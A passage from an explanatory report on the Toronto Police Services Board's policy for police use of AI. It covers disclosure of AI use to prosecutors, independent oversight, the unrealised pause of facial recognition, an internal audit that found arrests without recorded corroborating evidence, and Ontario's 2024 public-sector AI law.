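On criminal evidence, the LCO asked the Board only to acknowledge that prosecutors might use the results of AI tools and that the police would need to work with others on the legal questions. Courts would have to decide whether AI-generated evidence met the rules on due process and admissibility, and the LCO warned that it could be hard to tell what those rules required in a particular case.

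The Board went further by adding two duties that were not in the consultation draft. If a decision made with the help of AI may lead to a charge, the Service must disclose the AI's possible influence to the Crown (the public prosecutor). The Crown must disclose relevant material to the defence, so an accused person should have a chance to question the tool. The Chief must also develop a strategy for telling the Crown about the risks of tools that need a judge's authorization or may affect criminal proceedings. As in the draft, the section 7 report must analyse possible challenges to the admissibility of evidence from the tool, where relevant.

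The duty to tell the Crown is easiest to apply to a tool like NeoFace, which suggests a particular suspect. The Service says it discloses its use of NeoFace for prosecutions. The duty is harder to apply when AI affects a case indirectly. Suppose software recommends more patrols in a neighbourhood, and an officer there stops someone and finds drugs. The recommendation contributed to the charge, so the Board's wording seems to cover it, but the officer may not know why the patrol was there. The LCO anticipated part of this problem when it noted that some tools produce information that police do not use in individual investigations.

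Even for a direct match, the Crown can only pass on what the Service has recorded. Kosseim had asked the Board to require records of a system's inputs, how it reached each result, and what the human reviewer saw and then did. The Board requires AI use to be "auditable" but does not specify these records. Without them, prosecutors might be able to tell the defence that the police used AI, but not how it affected the decision to lay a charge.

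## Independent oversight and the facial recognition test

The LCO also wanted somebody outside the police to examine an AI tool as a whole, beyond what prosecutors and defence lawyers see in individual cases. In the last item of its advice, the Law Commission of Ontario (2021) wrote that "self-governance is not sufficient oversight" for AI that affects individual rights or could harm vulnerable groups. In its view, the best practice is for "some form of independent monitor" to review, audit and validate higher-risk systems before deployment and regularly during use. It did not say who the monitor should be, who would pay for it, or whether it could stop the police from using a tool.

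### The Board's powers

The Toronto Police Services Board gave itself most of the oversight. When the Chief asks to buy or use a High or Moderate risk tool, the Board may approve the request, ask for more analysis, allow a pilot, or add conditions such as extra auditing. It may also seek an independent review of the Chief's recommendations, but it does not have to. The Board could therefore approve a High risk tool that only the Service and the vendor had tested. A tool can be rated High risk because it has not been independently validated, but the Service does not then have to get it validated.

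After approval, the Chief tracks indicators of whether the tool is achieving its goal and whether it has unintended effects. The tracking continues until 12 months after full deployment for a Moderate risk tool and 24 months for a High risk one. The Chief reports to the Board within 15 months, and again within 27 months if the tool is High risk, and the Board decides whether the Service may keep using it. After that, the Chief has to report periodic reviews to the Board only if the Service has put the tool to a substantially new use. The LCO wanted independent checks to continue for as long as a tool is in use.

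People can raise concerns through the Board's web form. If the concerns are about a recently deployed High or Moderate risk tool, the executive director attaches a summary of them to the Chief's first report on that tool. The executive director passes on most other concerns once a year. The LCO had addressed its letter to Dubi Kanengisser, who was executive director by January 2024.

After the public consultation, the Board added audits to the policy to catch errors and unlawful use, but the auditors can be the Service's own employees.

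The Board has some claim to be the independent monitor itself, because its members are civilians outside the Chief's chain of command who consider the Chief's reports in public and can refuse approval. But it is also the legal employer of everyone in the Service and is responsible for providing adequate policing, so it has an interest in the outcome, and it depends on the Chief for most of its information. It is independent enough to make the final decision, but unless it hires someone to test a tool, nobody does the auditing and validation that the LCO described.

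A standing panel of experts could have done that work. The Board received a request for one, but its staff thought that any such panel should be provincial. One good reason for this is that a provincial panel could serve every force in Ontario, including those too small to pay for their own. But it also left Toronto without a panel until the province acted, and the province did not create one in its 2024 AI law. Toronto relies instead on the independent experts whom the Chief must consult about each High or Moderate risk tool. In *Use of New Artificial Intelligence Technologies Policy*, Slane explained that a group of Ontario academics studying public views on police facial recognition had focused their comments on two aspects of the consultation draft, one of which was oversight.

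### The rule on pausing existing tools

The Service had been using facial recognition for four years when the Board adopted the policy. Under section 19, the Chief must report an existing High or Moderate risk tool to the Board "as soon as it is identified", along with the plan to pause it within three months.

This tool should have been easy to identify, because the Board gives facial recognition as an example of High risk and had received a public report on this system in May 2019. Yet the Board did not receive the system's rating until 11 January 2024, almost two years after the policy took effect, in a general update on the Service's AI.

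The day before that meeting, two commissioners wrote to the Board's chair, Ann Morgan. Patricia DeGuire, chief commissioner of the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC), said in *Approval of high-risk technologies under the Toronto Police Services Board's Policy* (2024) that the OHRC knew of no public assessment of the system and no planned pause. She could not tell whether the update was supposed to be the section 19 report, but said that if it was, it contained too little about the pause, the possible harms and how the Service would reduce them. She warned that failing to address these points would significantly increase the risk of violating the Human Rights Code.

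In the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Update on the Implementation of the Board’s Policy* (2024), Kosseim worried that the Board was moving too fast and might finish its review of facial recognition the next day, just before her office published its guidance on the subject. She enclosed an advance copy of the guidance, which recommends that police test these systems for bias, use them only to find leads on people reasonably suspected of serious offences, and publish at least a summary of the privacy assessment.

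The Service holds about 1.5 million booking photos. Kosseim agreed with the OHRC that it should delete those from charges that did not lead to a conviction, and suggested doing so about a year after a case ends. This would answer the objection to searching photos of people whom no court has convicted.

The Toronto Police Services Board's news release about the meeting did not mention approving or pausing facial recognition, and it is unclear whether the Board made a decision about it. McPhail, Pratt and Singh (2025), in *AI and Systemic Oversight Mechanisms in Criminal Justice*, wrote that an outside observer could not tell what effect Kosseim's letter had, even though McPhail is an adviser in Kosseim's office. If the Chief had given the Board a plan to pause the system, the Service should have posted it with the system's entry on its public list, which shows no reports. The pause that the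 Board's policy required therefore seems not to have happened.

### What the Service's auditors found

The best evidence of how officers used the system is a report by the Service's internal auditors, included in the Toronto Police Services Board's *Public Meeting Agenda* (2025).

To request a search, an officer emails the forensic identification unit a form with a picture of an unknown suspect. The software gives each booking photo a similarity score from 0 to 10,000. It returns up to 200 photos and labels any that score above 5,000 as a "hit". The Service uses the software's default settings for the photo limit and the hit threshold. Because of the software's age, the Service gives the scores no weight and relies on the analyst's judgement. If the analyst finds a possible match, the investigator must find other evidence before arresting or charging the person.

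The auditors sampled searches from 2021 and 2022 and checked whether staff had followed the Service's rules and practices.

| Rule or practice | Files checked | Files that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| An arrest needs evidence besides the match | 62 | 17 |
| The analyst attaches notes supporting the match | 106 | 63 |
| The analyst adds a follow-up entry about the match | 106 | 11 |
| The investigator records what happened after the match | 106 | 9 |
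| Officers do not request a search for someone already identified | 150 | 3 |
| Officers use the system only in criminal investigations | 151 | 1 |

The most serious finding concerns 17 arrest files in which the auditors found no sign of evidence other than a facial recognition match. Officers may have arrested people based on the match alone, or they may have had other evidence and failed to record it. But in their reply, the Service's managers referred to cases that "did not possess the necessary corroborating evidence", which suggests a worse problem than poor record-keeping. The auditors also found that some officers had entered possible matches as suspects before any other evidence had identified them.

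The missing notes would make it hard for a defence lawyer to find out why an analyst had picked a particular face. Managers said the notes were missing because only two analysts shared the workload, and asked for two more analysts and a clerk.

Officers also routinely requested searches for minor crimes such as thefts from liquor stores, sometimes before the case had a lead investigator. Some of these cases went no further because the investigator had no time for them. The auditors recommended only that the lead investigator approve each request, whereas Kosseim's later guidance would limit the system to serious offences.

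The Service's figures on results were unreliable as well. In 30 of 151 files, the analysts' spreadsheet showed an arrest when officers had not made one and none was pending. Managers said the "arrest" column was meant to show whether the analyst had identified the right person. The auditors could not vouch for the Service's totals for searches, possible matches or arrests. Without reliable figures, the Board cannot tell whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks.

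Half of the 16 accounts with access to the system in November 2022 belonged to people who had retired or no longer used it, though staff corrected this within two days. Three employees shared an administrator account, so nobody could trace a change made through it to one person. In May 2022, Interpol requested a search for a suspect wanted in Brazil. The auditors did not know whether any law covered sharing results with foreign police and recommended getting a legal opinion, but managers preferred to consult lawyers case by case.

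Other results were good. Everyone who ran a search had first completed the required FBI training. Officers had filled in the request form for every search in the sample of 151 files, and all three possible matches involving photos of young people met the legal rules for releasing them. The auditors rated their findings a moderate risk to the Service and made 13 recommendations.

The auditors criticized their colleagues frankly, but this was not the kind of audit the LCO had in mind. They worked for the Service, and they checked procedures, access and records without testing how often the software makes mistakes or whether it makes more of them for some groups.

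The audit was also late. A 2017 privacy assessment had recommended an audit after a year of use, which would have been 2019. The Service's executive committee approved the finished audit on 27 September 2023, more than three months before the Board's January 2024 meeting. Kosseim seems not to have known this, because one of her reasons for delay was to give the Service time to complete the audit. The report's cover page barred anyone from circulating it without the Chief's approval. The report reached the Board's public agenda only in March 2025, for information rather than a decision. An independent monitor who reported directly to the Board could have shown it the 17 arrest files in January 2024.

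The same agenda shows that the auditors had not carried out a planned audit of licence plate readers in 2024 because they were still waiting for a work plan from Ontario's Ministry of Transportation.

### The LCO's assessment in 2025

The LCO returned to the policy in April 2025, when Thomas and Fritsch (2025), in *AI in Criminal Justice Project*, called it "a sophisticated document" and the most significant police AI policy in Canada. They wrote that many of the LCO's submissions "appear to have been adopted" but did not say which ones. Nye Thomas had signed the 2021 letter, so he was partly judging his own work.

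Thomas and Fritsch mainly criticize the policy because it is not legally binding, gives people no enforceable rights and has no penalties. It also covers only one of Ontario's 53 police services. They knew of only one other service with its own AI policy, in Durham, east of Toronto, where the board had adopted a shorter text without risk categories or a list of banned technologies. The other 51 could adopt real-time facial recognition or predictive policing without telling anyone. They wanted policies like Toronto's to supplement legislation, not replace it.

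They also criticized the policy as self-regulation with no independent oversight body or external review mechanism. This criticism slightly understates the Board's powers, since the Board can request an independent review, though nothing obliges it to. The facial recognition case supports their broader point, because the OHRC and the IPC could read the policy, compare it with what the Service had done and object in public, but could not make the Board act under it. McPhail and colleagues similarly distinguished the policy's transparency, which let Kosseim challenge the Low ratings, from its accountability, which they found limited.

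The assessment has two errors of detail. Thomas and Fritsch praised the policy's broad definition of AI and quoted the clause on privacy impact assessments, which the Board had deleted 15 months earlier. They also wrote that the OHRC had criticized the Service's Low ratings, but the letter they cited was only about facial recognition. Neither error affects their main criticisms.

### Ontario's 2024 AI law

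Binding rules would have to come from the province or the federal government. In November 2024, Ontario passed the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, its first law on AI in the public sector. Thomas and Fritsch concluded that the act does not apply to policing, because it takes its list of public bodies from Ontario's freedom of information statutes, which they read as not including police services.

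This is only partly right. McPhail and colleagues pointed out that the municipal freedom of information statute clearly covers police services boards, but thought it less clear whether the province could also include the police services themselves. *Ontario Bill 194* (Tessono, Gibson and colleagues, 2024) also lists the boards among the bodies that the bill would regulate.

But being on the list does not yet give police boards any AI duties. Under the Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024), which contains the AI law, these duties apply only to bodies that the provincial cabinet names in a regulation. The cabinet can require these bodies to inform the public about their AI, manage its risks and put a person in charge of overseeing its use. It can also ban particular uses. The province could therefore regulate police boards'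 use of AI without passing another law.

It does not seem to have named them. The OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organization that tracks AI policies, reported that the Act came into force in January 2025 and described it as a foundation for later regulations. There was no provincial framework when London's police board wrote its own policy, which also suggests this conclusion.

McPhail and colleagues asked whether Ontario should turn Toronto's risk categories into a regulation and ban the tools that the Board rates Extreme. Such a regulation would give the Board's rules the force of law and extend them to other cities, but it would not necessarily provide an independent monitor, because the Act does not create one. Singh (2024) reported in *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings* that Kosseim called the lack of explicit independent oversight a cause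 for concern.

### Other police boards and the overdue review

Without provincial rules, police boards have copied from each other. By 2026, York and London also had policies. The chair of London's board told a meeting that AI offered efficiency but brought risks to "privacy, bias and public confidence", according to Global News. Copying may make the rules more alike, but each board still decides what to copy and whether to have a policy.

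Section 22 of the Toronto board's policy requires the Board to review the policy at least every three years and to consider any report that the Service has rated a tool too low. The first review was due by February 2025. If the 2024 amendment counts as that review, the next is due by January 2027. In August 2026 the policy's review date was still blank. The Board has promised a review by the end of 2027, which would miss either deadline.

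The LCO's work was also unfinished in April 2025. Thomas and Fritsch invited comments until 7 July and said that a final report would recommend changes to law and policy.
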